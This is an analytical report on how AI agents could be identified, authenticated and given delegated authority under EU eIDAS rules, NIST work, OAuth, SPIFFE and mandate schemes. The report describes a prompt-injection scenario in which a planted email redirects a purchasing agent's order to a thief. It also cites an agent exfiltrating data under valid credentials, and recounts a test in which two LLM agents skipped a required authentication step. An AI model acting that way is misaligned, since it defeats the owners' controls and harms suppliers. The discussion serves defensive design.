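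To enrol the purchasing agent, the issuer would need access to the firm's stock database and ordering system, and would have to test orders without buying anything. The resulting credential would name the model, list both tools and give a score. The sample credential in Xu and colleagues shows 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a general benchmark for agents, with 0.75 for using tools in a web shop. Such a score might help somebody choose an agent, but it doesn't help a supplier much with a particular order, because it doesn't reflect the manufacturer's own instructions on when to reorder and how much. The attributes the issuer verifies don't include those instructions.

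The supplier would care most about the check on the controller, which is less strict in AgentDID than in eIDAS. A website with a verified owner may be enough to pass, and a fraudster can register a domain that resembles the manufacturer's name. The issuer could close this gap by requiring a company credential from the controller before testing anything else.

### Registering the agent under a responsible holder

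A third proposal starts with the responsible party but still gives each agent its own entry. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper calls this the legal attribution gap. The gap affects gains as well as losses, since somebody also has to own the data and income that an agent generates.

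Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would register every AI system as a "legal object" and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Each object comes with smart legal instruments, which are legal documents that software can evaluate while the agent is acting. These documents can include a clause that incorporates the statutes and court decisions in force at that moment. Blycha and colleagues want an independent registry for these objects and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

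The manufacturer would first prove its own identity as a legal person and then register the purchasing agent as an object under its name. The supplier could learn from one entry which agent it is dealing with and which firm is responsible. If the purchasing agent malfunctioned, the manufacturer could withdraw that entry without affecting its customer-service agent. It could not do this if both agents shared one code. The design also fits the wording of Article 3(43) well. If a member state recognised such a registry, the registry could become an authentic source for the attributes of objects.

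It's less clear what counts as one agent. Blycha and colleagues define "AI agent" to include an agent created by another agent, an agent's copy of itself, and a system of several agents working together. If the purchasing agent starts three helpers to compare offers, the manufacturer might have one agent, four, or five if the group counts as well. A registry needs a firm rule for counting agents. Without one, two companies with identical software could have very different numbers of entries, and a supplier wouldn't know whether a withdrawn entry also covered the helpers.

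The architecture is also untested. Blycha and colleagues list as open questions the registry's governance, its basis in legislation, a formal threat model and empirical validation. Estonia's experience suggests that passing the legislation won't be quick, given how much resistance a single number for each person's agent has met.

### Whether an agent can have an identity of its own

These designs disagree about whether an issuer can identify anything about an agent apart from its owner. NextgenID, a US company that sells identity checks at the highest American level (IAL3), firmly rejects this possibility in *IAL3 and the Identity Assurance Problem in Agentic AI*. The company argues that identity assurance levels do not apply to software, and that an agent merely carries out a limited, temporary delegation from a human. In its view, what matters is how thoroughly someone checked that human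 and how the human's authority reached the agent.

NextgenID profits from this conclusion, especially the requirement that the human be proofed at IAL3, but there is a good argument for the basic point. Identity proofing compares an applicant with a record that somebody else made earlier. It works for people because each has one body, which matches one record. Two copies of a program match the same record equally well, and the owner can rewrite the program after the check. An issuer can test what an agent can do, as AgentDID does, but it has nothing to compare the agent with to establish who it is.

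Xu and colleagues want agents to keep a stable identifier as they move between platforms and work with strangers. If each platform identifies agents in its own way, nobody can recognise an agent they have met elsewhere. American standards work points in a similar direction. According to NextgenID, a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed treating agents as distinct non-human identities that organisations manage from creation to retirement.

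Despite their differences, both sides can accept that an agent needs its own identifier and that someone must vouch for it. NextgenID objects to agents that borrow a human's login, and the obvious remedy is a separate credential for the agent. AgentDID describes agents' identities as self-managed, but a controller still generates the agent's keys and vouches for it.

They still differ on how much the identifier should mean when the software changes. Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 200 correct orders over two years, and the manufacturer then replaces its model. If the agent keeps its identifier, the supplier is relying on a record that a different model earned. If each new model requires a new identifier, the agent will rarely keep one long enough to build a record.

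A company can similarly replace its entire staff and keep its name. The name remains useful because the company keeps its debts and assets, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice from last year can still sue it. An agent has no debts or assets of its own. Its past orders are evidence of how well the manufacturer runs its purchasing, and the supplier can record them under the manufacturer's name. This favours a lasting identity for the owner and a plain identifier for the agent. Credentials about the model or the tools can still be useful where the software matters, for example to a hospital that lets an outside agent read patient data. These credentials should expire quickly because the facts they certify soon go out of date.

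In business, though, the "human" in NextgenID's argument has to include companies. Even a perfect identity check on an employee doesn't show the supplier that the employee had the right to buy for the firm. Under the eIDAS rules for companies, an issuer could enrol the manufacturer at level high and add a short-lived attestation that the firm operates an agent with a particular public key. That would fit the existing definitions and give the supplier a firm to invoice, without requiring anyone to decide whether software is an object.

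## Authenticating a running agent

Suppose the Portuguese manufacturer has enrolled at level high and has an attestation that it operates an agent with a certain public key. The German supplier receives an order signed with the matching private key. The supplier knows whose key it is, but not whether the manufacturer's agent or a thief with a copy of the key signed the order. Authentication has to settle that at the time of the order.

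Software meets the eIDAS login requirement for dynamic authentication more easily than people do. The proof must change with every login, and a program can sign a new random number in a fraction of a second, as often as needed. The requirements on authentication factors are harder for software to meet.

### Two factors in one memory

The European Commission's Annex defines an authentication factor as a factor "confirmed as being bound to a person". An AI agent is not a person, so an issuer can't bind a factor to it. The issuer can instead bind a key to the company that made the agent, because a company is a legal person, and treat the agent as the tool that uses the key.

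An agent has no physical attribute, so the two factors required from level substantial upwards would have to be something it knows and something it possesses. People keep these apart without trying, because the PIN is in the owner's head and the card is in a pocket, so a pickpocket gets only the card. An agent's PIN and private key are both strings of characters in files, and they may be in the same folder, in which case anyone who copies the folder has both.

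The European Union's regulation defines strong user authentication as requiring independent factors, so that a breach of one leaves the others reliable. Two secrets stored in the same memory do not meet this requirement, even if the manufacturer calls one a password and the other a key.

The manufacturer could move the private key into a security chip and leave the PIN on the server. An intruder who copies the server's disk would then get the PIN without the key. But an intruder who controls the running server can read the PIN and use the chip to sign, just as the agent does. The chip still helps, because the intruder can't copy the key and can't use it once the manufacturer regains control of the server. The PIN adds very little, so for software, one well-protected key is probably better than two factors that only look separate.

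Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity*, an analysis of about 80 sources, why the factors used to authenticate people don't transfer to agents. An agent has no body, is easy to copy, and may run too briefly for a normal login session. Its behaviour can't replace a fingerprint either, since the same input may produce different outputs. They conclude that authentication should focus on the running process and tie it to the person or organisation responsible.

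Common practice falls far short of this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which are essentially long passwords for programs. Only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right. NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* warns that such keys do not prove identity, because they work for anyone who has them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A fixed key like this would not meet the level substantial.

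### What hardware keys, workload identity and attestation prove

Level high requires an agent's key to withstand copying, so the key has to stay inside hardware such as a security chip. A valid signature shows that somebody had access to this chip, but the supplier can't tell which program requested the signature.

Programs usually log in once and receive a token, a small signed file that they send with later requests. An ordinary token works for anyone who presents it. A standard called DPoP (Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession) removes this weakness. The program generates a pair of keys, the login server ties the token to the public key, and the program signs each request with the private key. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. Otsuka and colleagues consider this protection especially important for agents, whose tokens tend to last longer and pass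 through more intermediaries than those of human users.

Workload identity is a way to identify a particular running process. The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and its reference software works roughly like this:

1. The operator registers the properties that a process must have to receive a certain identity. They can include the user account it runs under, the machine it runs on and a fingerprint of its container image, the package that holds the program and everything it needs to run.
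2. A small monitoring program on each machine inspects any process that asks for an identity.
3. If the properties match, the process receives a short-lived certificate.
4. The process uses the certificate to open an encrypted connection to another process, which presents its own certificate in return.

Nobody has to type a password or copy a secret onto the machine, and a rogue program on the same computer can't simply ask for the purchasing agent's certificate. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with related standards in production. SPIFFE is less useful on its own between companies that don't know each other. The manufacturer or its hosting company runs the system that issues the certificates, so the German supplier has little basis for trusting one.

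Remote attestation can give an outsider evidence about the code itself. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that protects it even from the machine's owner. The hardware signs a statement of which code is running there, and someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the code's fingerprint with the expected one. The supplier would have to know which fingerprint to expect, but a bearings dealer can't examine an agent's code, so a testing laboratory or similar body would have to do so and publish the result.

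| Check | What a valid result shows | What can change without the check failing |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a security chip | The signature came from this chip | The program, the model and the instructions |
| Proof-of-possession token | The sender of the request has the key that belongs to the token | The program, the model and the instructions |
| Workload identity | The process had the registered properties when it received its certificate | A model on another company's servers; instructions that the agent loads after starting |
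| Remote attestation | A protected area of the machine is running code with this fingerprint | A model on another company's servers; instructions outside the fingerprinted files; any text the agent reads |

Suppose the company that rents out the model replaces it with a different one. The purchasing agent still runs the same program from the same container image and signs with the same chip, so it passes all four checks, although a different model now decides what to order. The agent can also pass after an employee edits instructions that it loads from a database.

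One remedy is to include more in the fingerprint. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposed framework that adds fingerprints of the model's parameters and software version to the agent's identifier record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This suits a downloaded model, but the manufacturer would have to update the record after every harmless change. An issuer faces the same problem when it enrols the configured software.

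SVIP, a protocol proposed for rented models, uses a model's internal calculations to show which model produced an output. Checking every output could catch a firm that switches to a cheaper model after passing AgentDID's watermark test. But the supplier sees only the finished order, so the manufacturer would have to pass the evidence on. Even then, the supplier would know which model wrote the order but not what instructions the model had.

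### Sole control of the wallet

The manufacturer could also let the agent use the company's EU wallet. Article 5a of the EU's regulation requires wallets to let users present their data "under the sole control of the user" and gives users full control over the use of the wallet. It isn't obvious whether these rules allow an agent to present a credential.

The user of a wallet can be a company, which has to act through an employee or a computer system, so sole control can't mean that the user carries out every step in person. The regulation's rules on signatures and seals also let a specialist provider manage the signing device on the user's behalf. By analogy, a company could control its wallet even if somebody else ran the hardware. But such a provider doesn't decide what to sign, whereas an agent would decide when to present a credential.

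Article 3 does not define "sole control". On a strict reading, the user must approve every presentation. The official guidance supports this reading, since its example for level high is a key that needs the user's active consent. On a looser reading, the user only has to set the rules, be able to stop the agent at any time and be able to see what it has done in the transaction log that every wallet must provide. The looser reading is more practical for companies, but a manufacturer that relied on it would take a legal risk.

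Having the user approve each presentation of a credential is the safest choice legally, and the technology for it exists. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the agent sends a request to an identity provider, which prompts the user on their phone and issues the agent a token if the user approves. A purchasing manager could easily check a single €12,000 order this way. But if the agent asks 40 suppliers for quotes and each wants to see a credential, the manager gets 40 prompts. NIST compares the likely result to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one without thinking. Approval given without thinking is poor evidence that the manager agreed to the request. Otsuka and colleagues also doubt that a protocol with a human approval step can keep up with autonomous agents.

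With approval in advance, the manager would agree to a plan, such as reordering bearings this month up to a certain sum. NIST reports that AI companies are working on approved "flight plans" of this kind. If the limits exist only in the agent's instructions, a malfunctioning or misled agent can exceed them, so a separate program has to hold the key and compare each request with the plan before signing. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, the token vault. The agent receives only a reference to a credential, so an attacker who breaks into the agent can't steal the credential itself. The vault either contacts the other service on the agent's behalf or issues a short-lived token for a single use.

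The manufacturer could also give the agent its own key or wallet. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them, which avoids the problems of a borrowed login. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is looking at agent authenticators bound to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, and iProov, a face-verification company, among those building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval.

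A separate wallet for the agent would not count as an EU wallet, so no relying party would have to accept it. This makes little difference to the manufacturer here, since the German supplier doesn't have to accept an EU wallet either.

The options also work together. An employee could use the company's wallet once to introduce the agent's key to a new supplier. The agent would then sign orders with its own key, and a separate program would enforce the limits. The manager would approve new suppliers but see only the orders that exceed the limits, and the company's wallet would stay under human control.

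### A login run by a language model

A separate program can also carry out the authentication procedure itself. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin tested what happens when the language model does this instead. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built a prototype with two "security domains", which stand for two organisations, and two agents in each. Every agent has a decentralised identifier on a shared ledger, as in AgentDID, and a wallet for its private key and its verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed credentials. The design works as follows:

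1. A new agent receives a basic credential, which states little more than that it is an agent.
2. It presents this credential to an issuing agent in its own organisation, which presents its own credentials in return.
3. If both are satisfied, the issuing agent gives the new one a fuller credential, which can state its role, abilities or permissions.
4. When the agent contacts an agent from the other organisation, the two exchange their fuller credentials. Each checks the signatures with public keys from the ledger and decides whether it trusts the issuer.

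Ordinary software created and checked the signatures, which a language model can't do itself. The model ran everything else by following a list of steps in plain language, passing credentials to the checking software and deciding what to do next. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave the model this role because credentials could contain free text that only a model can interpret, and because the model could adapt the procedure, for example by having only one side authenticate when that was appropriate.

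The tests of the prototype used several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Each model had 100 attempts at the procedure inside each organisation and ten at the exchange between the two organisations. GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded in the exchange and inside one organisation, but it often failed inside the other, although the instructions were largely the same. One cause was that the two systems gave the model access to its tools in different ways.

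The models made mistakes that a conventional program wouldn't make. Some lost data they had already received and requested it again. Others waited indefinitely for a message after the authentication had succeeded, or acted as if they were at a different step from the other agent. In several cases a model left out a required field or misspelled an attribute when passing on a credential, so the signature no longer matched.

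These mistakes were a nuisance, but they didn't let an impostor in. When a model damaged a credential, the signature check rejected it. In a more worrying run, an agent failed to authenticate itself while requesting a credential, and the two agents agreed that a check in one direction was enough for the issuer to go ahead, although the instructions required both sides to authenticate. The researchers had wanted the model to be flexible about this step. A credential issued this way carries a genuine signature, so a relying party that sees it later can't detect the missing check.

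It was the only such incident in several hundred runs, but the tests didn't include an attacker who tried to talk an agent out of a check. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on their implementation and do not prove that the approach is unworkable. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably complete the procedure more often. Still, a high success rate is a weak guarantee for a step that must never be skipped, and a few lines of ordinary code can enforce that step every time. Rodriguez Garzon's team plans to move credential handling into such code. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret the other side's credentials.

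Ordinary code would also be faster. Looking up keys on the ledger and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time, and the model accounted for most of the rest. The prototype doesn't address the problem of keeping two authentication factors in one memory, because the researchers kept the private keys in ordinary files for simplicity.

### Valid credentials on a misled agent's order

Even a perfect login procedure would not protect the supplier from a misled agent. The purchasing agent reads price lists, websites and emails from strangers. Its language model receives this material as text, just as it receives the manufacturer's instructions, and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

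Suppose a thief sends the agent an email saying that the manufacturer's warehouse has moved. The agent acts on the email and orders €12,000 of bearings from the honest German supplier, for delivery to the thief's address. The security chip signs the order as usual. The process still has its registered properties, and remote attestation confirms that the code is unmodified, because the code is meant to read emails. The supplier's checks all pass, so it ships the bearings to the thief.

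Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that a cryptographically correct message must also be correct in meaning. They describe an agent that follows an attacker's instructions to copy sensitive data out of a database while presenting valid proof that it is authorized to access it. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, for example if the model invents a tool call or behaves differently after an update.

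One reply is that authentication isn't meant to judge conduct. The European Union's regulation defines it as a process that confirms someone's identity or the origin and integrity of data. The order did come from the manufacturer's agent, and nobody altered it on the way. Similarly, when an employee who logged in correctly falls for a fake email, people don't treat the mistake as a failure of the smart card used to log in.

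The reply is right about what authentication means, but human logins have long given relying parties something more. When someone reads a request on a phone and approves it, the supplier learns that a person at least had the chance to see the transaction and stop it. An agent's signature doesn't provide that assurance. Agents may also be misled on a larger scale, because planted text can within minutes mislead every copy of an agent that reads it, while employees might notice something odd or ask a colleague.

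So the extra checks have to come from outside authentication. Otsuka and colleagues describe several proposals:

- A separate program intercepts each action before it happens and blocks it if it breaks a rule about which tools the agent may use, in what sequence and under what conditions.
- The issuer attaches a "behavioural contract" to the agent's identity. Software monitors whether the agent complies and can shut it down if it doesn't.
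- Systems that detect unusual behaviour feed into the validation of credentials, so that signs of a hijacking lead to revocation. This is still a research goal.
- A person confirms the decisions that matter most, without having to approve everything else.

The first three depend on behaviour that software can observe, so a harmful order that looks normal may get through. The thief orders the usual product at a normal price. A spending limit wouldn't stop the order, but a rule that goods may go only to the firm's registered sites would. The supplier could make a similar check by comparing the delivery address with the commercial register, or by phoning the manufacturer before the first shipment.

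Neither of these checks requires knowing why the agent placed the order. Otsuka and colleagues would like to verify that an agent's reasoning is genuine, but they suspect that technical identity systems may never be able to prove this. For a bearings order, checking the address is easier and probably good enough.

### NIST's work on agent identity

No official standard defines how strong an agent's login should be. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, "What constitutes a strong authentication for an AI agent?" in a concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They also asked how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to prevent prompt injection or limit its damage. One suggestion is to track the source of an agent's input and consider it before allowing an action. The manufacturer's system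 could then treat an order with a new address from an unknown sender as risky.

NIST wants to build a working demonstration from commercially available products and publish a practical guide. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE and OAuth, which lets a program obtain limited access to a service without the user's password. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. The announcement still describes the demonstration as planned.

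On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Its August blog post on common mistakes began a series, which *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued in late October.

Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work. The manufacturer could use the resulting guide to manage its purchasing agent, but the German supplier will have to wait longer for help because that agent is external to it.

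NIST wants to build on existing identity standards and argues that many of the problems with agents are decades old. Otsuka and colleagues argue that adapting systems designed for humans will fail and that agent identity must be designed from first principles. For authentication, their own evidence favours NIST. They rate SPIFFE, an existing standard made to identify software, as ready for production. Their case is stronger where one agent passes a task to another, which passes it to a third, because they found no production-ready standard that lets each service along the way trace the authority back to the person who first gave it.

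## Delegated authority

By authenticating the Portuguese manufacturer's agent, the German supplier learns that the order came from software the manufacturer operates, but not whether the agent may spend €12,000 or agree to pay after thirty days. The same doubt arises with human buyers, for whom eIDAS has a rule that links an employee's credential to the company's.

### From a company to its employee

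Section 2.1.4 of the European Commission's Annex on assurance levels calls this link a "binding". If the manufacturer and its purchasing manager each have an eID, a binding between the two lets the manager act for the firm online. Each country has its own procedures for creating, suspending, renewing and revoking bindings, and the conditions depend on the level:

- At low, the manager must have passed an identity check at level low or above, and no authoritative source may list the manager as barred from acting for the firm.
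- At substantial, the identity check must have reached at least level substantial. An authoritative source, such as a commercial register, must also contain the binding, and someone must verify it on the basis of such a source.
- At high, the identity check must have reached level high. The verification must use the firm's unique national identifier and data that uniquely identify the manager.

The manager may let somebody else use the binding, for example a deputy during a holiday. The deputy has to be "another natural person", and the manager remains accountable.

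An AI agent can't serve as the deputy. Deleting the word "natural" would not change this, because software is not a legal person either, and several other conditions assume a human representative.

| Rule for a human representative | What an agent would need |
|---|---|
| Only another natural person may receive the delegation | A further permitted recipient: software that the company operates and identifies by a public key |
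| The representative has passed an identity check | An identity check of the person who gives the authority, and proof that the key belongs to the company's agent |
| No official source lists the representative as barred from acting | A check that the company has not switched the agent off |
| Data uniquely identify the representative | An identifier for the agent in a source that the supplier can consult |
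| The delegating person remains accountable | No change |
| No rule on limits | Permitted goods, amounts, payment terms and dates |

The accountability rule carries over best to AI agents. If a deputy abuses the binding, the firm can pursue the deputy as well as the manager, but an AI agent has no money or job to lose. The Annex doesn't define "accountable", so other laws determine who bears the loss.

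The largest addition is a spending limit. A binding connects the manager to the firm, but section 2.1.4 doesn't require it to include one. With people, a supplier can partly fill this gap from experience, since a purchasing manager can normally buy bearings and an intern normally can't. An agent has no job title from which the supplier could infer what it is allowed to buy.

The manufacturer could avoid the question of delegation by treating the agent as its own tool, like its accounting software. The manufacturer itself would then place the order, and eIDAS lets a company mark a document as its own.

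### What a company's seal proves

Because eIDAS reserves signatures for natural persons and seals for legal persons, an AI agent can't be a signatory. If the agent used a manager's key to sign an order, it still wouldn't be the signatory, and the order would appear to carry the signature of a manager who may never have seen it.

The rules on seals allow more automation than the rules on signatures. For an advanced signature, a grade with stricter security requirements, the signatory must be able to keep the key under "sole control", while for an advanced seal the company need only be able to keep the key under its "control". No employee has to approve each seal, so an invoicing system can seal thousands of invoices overnight. The manufacturer's purchasing system could seal the bearings order in the same way.

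A valid seal shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it since. If the seal is "qualified", meaning that the company made it with a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, the law presumes both are true. The German supplier could then be confident that the order came from the manufacturer and that nobody had changed €12,000 to €21,000.

The seal doesn't show who or what decided to place the order, or whether that decision was authorized. It also doesn't limit the order's value, because the same key can seal an order for €12 or €12 million. The regulation gives a qualified signature the legal effect of a handwritten one but has no such rule for seals, so national contract law determines whether a sealed order binds the manufacturer. This seldom matters for bearings, since an ordinary purchase usually requires no signature. Where the law does require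 one, as it does for certain guarantees, a human representative has to sign.

An agent with free access to the seal can speak for the whole company on any subject. A separate program that holds the key and enforces the agent's limits would protect the manufacturer, but the supplier cannot tell from the seal whether such a program exists. The supplier therefore needs a statement of the agent's limits that it can check itself.

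### Authorisations in the European Business Wallet

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate European Business Wallet for companies and public bodies. The existing regulation requires member states to provide wallets to companies as well as people, but it is unclear how a company's wallet would work. Under the proposal, member states would have to provide those wallets only to natural persons. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026) contains the compromise text that went to national ministers in June.

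A company would own the wallet and authorise users to perform specified actions with it. For example, a manufacturer could give its managing director full rights and let its purchasing manager present certain attestations. Users can be natural persons, legal persons, or natural persons who represent somebody else. This definition covers an employee or an outside accounting firm but, like eIDAS itself, doesn't cover an AI agent.

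Wallet providers would have to make users' roles verifiable and revocable. They would also have to detect and prevent expired authorisations and "over-delegation" in real time. The text doesn't define over-delegation, but it presumably covers users passing on more rights than they have.

However, these authorisations wouldn't settle whether someone may legally act for the company. Under Recital 18, they are technical and do not create, limit or otherwise affect a power of attorney or legal mandate. A power of attorney gives one person the legal power to act for another, and the rules differ between countries. According to the Council of the European Union, Cyprus, which chaired the talks among member states, added exemptions for powers of attorney in response to governments' remaining concerns. The governments would accept a common system for operating wallets as long as it didn't change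 their laws on representation.

A user's rights in a company's digital wallet can differ from their legal powers. If a manufacturer withdraws its purchasing manager's power to buy but forgets to update the wallet, the manager can still use it to seal an order. A newly appointed director may have full legal power to represent the firm but no access to its wallet. The sealed order alone shows the supplier that the wallet allowed the action, but doesn't prove that the user had legal power to take it.

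For that, the supplier would need an attestation of the power itself. The existing regulation lists powers and mandates to represent others among the attributes that qualified issuers must be able to verify electronically. The Business Wallet would also have to be compatible with the EU digital power of attorney, a standard form for authorising someone to represent a company in another member state. Both measures help verify the purchasing manager's authority, but they do not cover an AI agent's.

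Two other features of the Council's text would be useful for agents. Wallets must support interaction without manual intervention, so software could operate one as a tool. A company could also have the wallet provider issue attestations about facts for which the company is the primary source, and link them to other attestations in a chain. The manufacturer, as the primary source for its own purchasing limits, could have the provider attest that a certain key may order bearings for up to €12,000 and link this to an attestation of the manufacturer's identity. This is an inference from general provisions, since the text mentions agentic AI only as a use that later technical rules might enable.

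The wallet is not yet law. Member states settled their negotiating position on 9 June and hoped for a final deal before the end of the year, according to MLex's *EU governments back European business wallets, paving way for Parliament talks* (2026). In September, MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026) reported that EU lawmakers had approved an amended draft. On 29 October, the legislative tracker BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets* still listed the proposal as in trilogues, the negotiations between Parliament and Council. Even after adoption, the Council's version would give the Commission another year to write the technical standards.

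Some companies want work on agents to start sooner. WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, a position paper of February 2026, proposes extending the EU's wallet framework to them. WE BUILD is a consortium that tests EU wallets for businesses, and the signatories include managers from Google, Visa Europe, Bosch, Ericsson and the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce. In their example, someone tells an agent to buy shoes of a particular brand and model in size 37 for up to €100, and only from a merchant that can prove it is genuine. The wallet framework would confirm:

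- that the payer holds the payment credential
- that the agent belongs to the payer
- that the merchant and its agent are genuine
- that the two agents, and the parties behind them, can authenticate each other

Merchants have their own reason to want this, because they now block some legitimate agents that look like bots.

WE BUILD asks the EU to bring the interested parties together to form a strategy, and standards bodies to set up working groups on wallets and agents. It recommends that the EU prioritise pilots and regulate only where strictly necessary. Google and Visa, which both offer systems for agent payments, would benefit from this approach. Starting with pilots is still sensible for attestations, since a pilot can test, without any change in the law, whether suppliers find a statement of an agent's limits useful. But a pilot can't make an agent an authorised wallet user, because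 the proposed definition would exclude agents. The paper also doesn't say who would issue an agent's credential or what a mandate must contain, though engineers have worked out more of this detail.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

One method builds on the access tokens that programs send with their requests. OAuth token exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a program trade existing tokens for a new one that names two parties. Suppose that the manufacturer buys through an online trading portal that already accepts tokens from the manufacturer's login server:

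1. The purchasing manager logs in and receives a token in the manager's name.
2. The agent logs in with its own key and receives a token in its name.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the login server and asks for a token that it can use on the portal.
4. The server checks the two tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager.
5. It issues a new token with the manager as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". The server can restrict the token to one portal, certain actions and a few minutes.
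6. The portal checks the token, applies the restrictions and records that the agent placed the order for the manager.

This solves the main problem with a borrowed login, because the portal can give the agent fewer rights than the manager and tell the two apart in its records. The standard also allows a token that names only the user, which it calls impersonation. A firm that chooses this option for convenience will have the same problem as with a borrowed login.

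*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to agents that deal with outside services, using three tokens. The first comes from the user's identity provider and identifies the user. The second describes the agent, including its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. The service can then examine the user's own grant of authority, whereas the OAuth portal had to rely on the login server's decision.

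The drawback is that OpenID Connect, the login standard behind the design, can require a separate sign-in for each service provider the agent uses, according to the argument summarised in GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). Signed credentials that the agent carries reduce dependence on a central provider.

A more basic problem is that the German supplier has never dealt with the manufacturer's login server, and a fraudster can also set up a server that signs tokens naming any manager and any agent. Tokens work well between organisations that have already agreed whose servers to accept, but an organisation without such an agreement needs a mandate it can trace back to somebody it already trusts.

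### Mandates that the agent carries

GLEIF proposes such a mandate, the Agent Mandate Credential. GLEIF's company identifier, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), has a signed digital version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI, which lets a company prove its identity and the roles of its officers. The new credential would add an agent to the end of this chain:

1. The manufacturer has an LEI and a vLEI credential for the company.
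2. The chief financial officer (CFO) has a credential for that role.
3. The CFO creates an identifier for the agent under their own. The record of the CFO's keys then ties the agent to the CFO from the beginning.
4. The CFO signs the mandate. It contains the permitted kinds of action, any transaction limits, the permitted business partners and the period of validity.
5. When the agent wants to make a payment, it sends the payment provider the instruction together with the chain from company to officer to mandate.
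6. The payment provider verifies the chain, checks that the CFO has not withdrawn the mandate and compares the payment with the limits. It then pays using its own internal credentials, so the agent never holds the password to the account.

Each action leaves a signed record. Many companies require two people to release a payment, and GLEIF wants the system to support mandates that several officers must sign.

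GLEIF designed this for payments, but the German supplier could check the same chain before accepting an order on credit. It would see which company is buying and which officer authorized the agent. If the mandate had a field for payment terms, the supplier could also check whether the agent may ask for thirty days to pay.

In this design, the agent has an identifier under a human's, so each of its actions can be traced to a verified person in a verified organisation. The agent doesn't become an officer of the company. The arrangement resembles the one in section 2.1.4, where the delegating manager remains accountable, except that the recipient is software. GLEIF acknowledges that courts in some countries may not accept advance permission as enough human involvement. The chain also proves only that the CFO signed, not that the CFO had the power to authorise the purchase, which depends on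 company law and the firm's internal rules.

The credential doesn't exist yet. GLEIF still has to define its data format, and payment providers have no standard interface for checking it. GLEIF runs the LEI system, so it gains from any scheme that ties agents to LEIs. The chain would work just as well with a different first link, such as a company credential at the eIDAS assurance level "high".

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for individual purchases instead of a standing authority. In the version Google launched in 2025, if the user is present to approve the purchase, the agent fills a shopping cart, the merchant signs its contents and price, and the user signs to accept them, which creates a cart mandate. If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate in advance, which lets the agent buy when an offer meets conditions such as the product, a price ceiling and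 an expiry date. WE BUILD's order for size 37 shoes under €100 would fit an intent mandate. The card network and the bank also receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

With a cart mandate, the user has approved the exact transaction. This gives the merchant better evidence than a standing authority can, and it would expose an agent that had picked the wrong product. An intent mandate leaves the final choice to the agent, so its value depends on how precise its conditions are. Software can check "up to €100" without judgment, but "at a reasonable price" would leave the decision to the agent that the mandate is meant to restrain.

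AP2 is a poor fit for the bearings order because Google designed it for consumers who pay merchants, and the manufacturer wants to pay by invoice a month later. The intent mandate would still be a good model for a business version. The manufacturer would sign a mandate in advance stating the product, price ceiling, payment terms and delivery site, and the supplier would check the order against it.

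### Limits fixed at issue and checks at run time

Some of the facts that determine whether an agent may act can change after the CFO signs the mandate. GLEIF therefore separates what a mandate should contain when it is issued from what a program should check at each transaction. It credits the distinction to Marija Vlajković of the World Bank, who contrasts relatively stable authorities with policies that keep changing.

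| Fixed at issue | Checked at run time |
|---|---|
| Which agent may act, and for whom | Whether the company has withdrawn the mandate |
| Permitted business partners | Whether a partner is now on a sanctions or exclusion list |
| Maximum amount | How much of the amount the agent has already used |
| Kinds of transaction | Whether this transaction meets current company policy and local law |

A company that wrote everything into the mandate would have to reissue it whenever a sanctions list changed, which GLEIF considers impractical. GLEIF instead treats the mandate as a document with a changing state. A supplier can keep a copy of the document, which stays the same until it expires, but the state can change between any two orders.

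A payment card has a number and an expiry date, but before each purchase the bank also checks whether enough money is available. The bank can do this because it sees every payment from the account. When an agent orders from many suppliers through different systems, no single intermediary sees every order.

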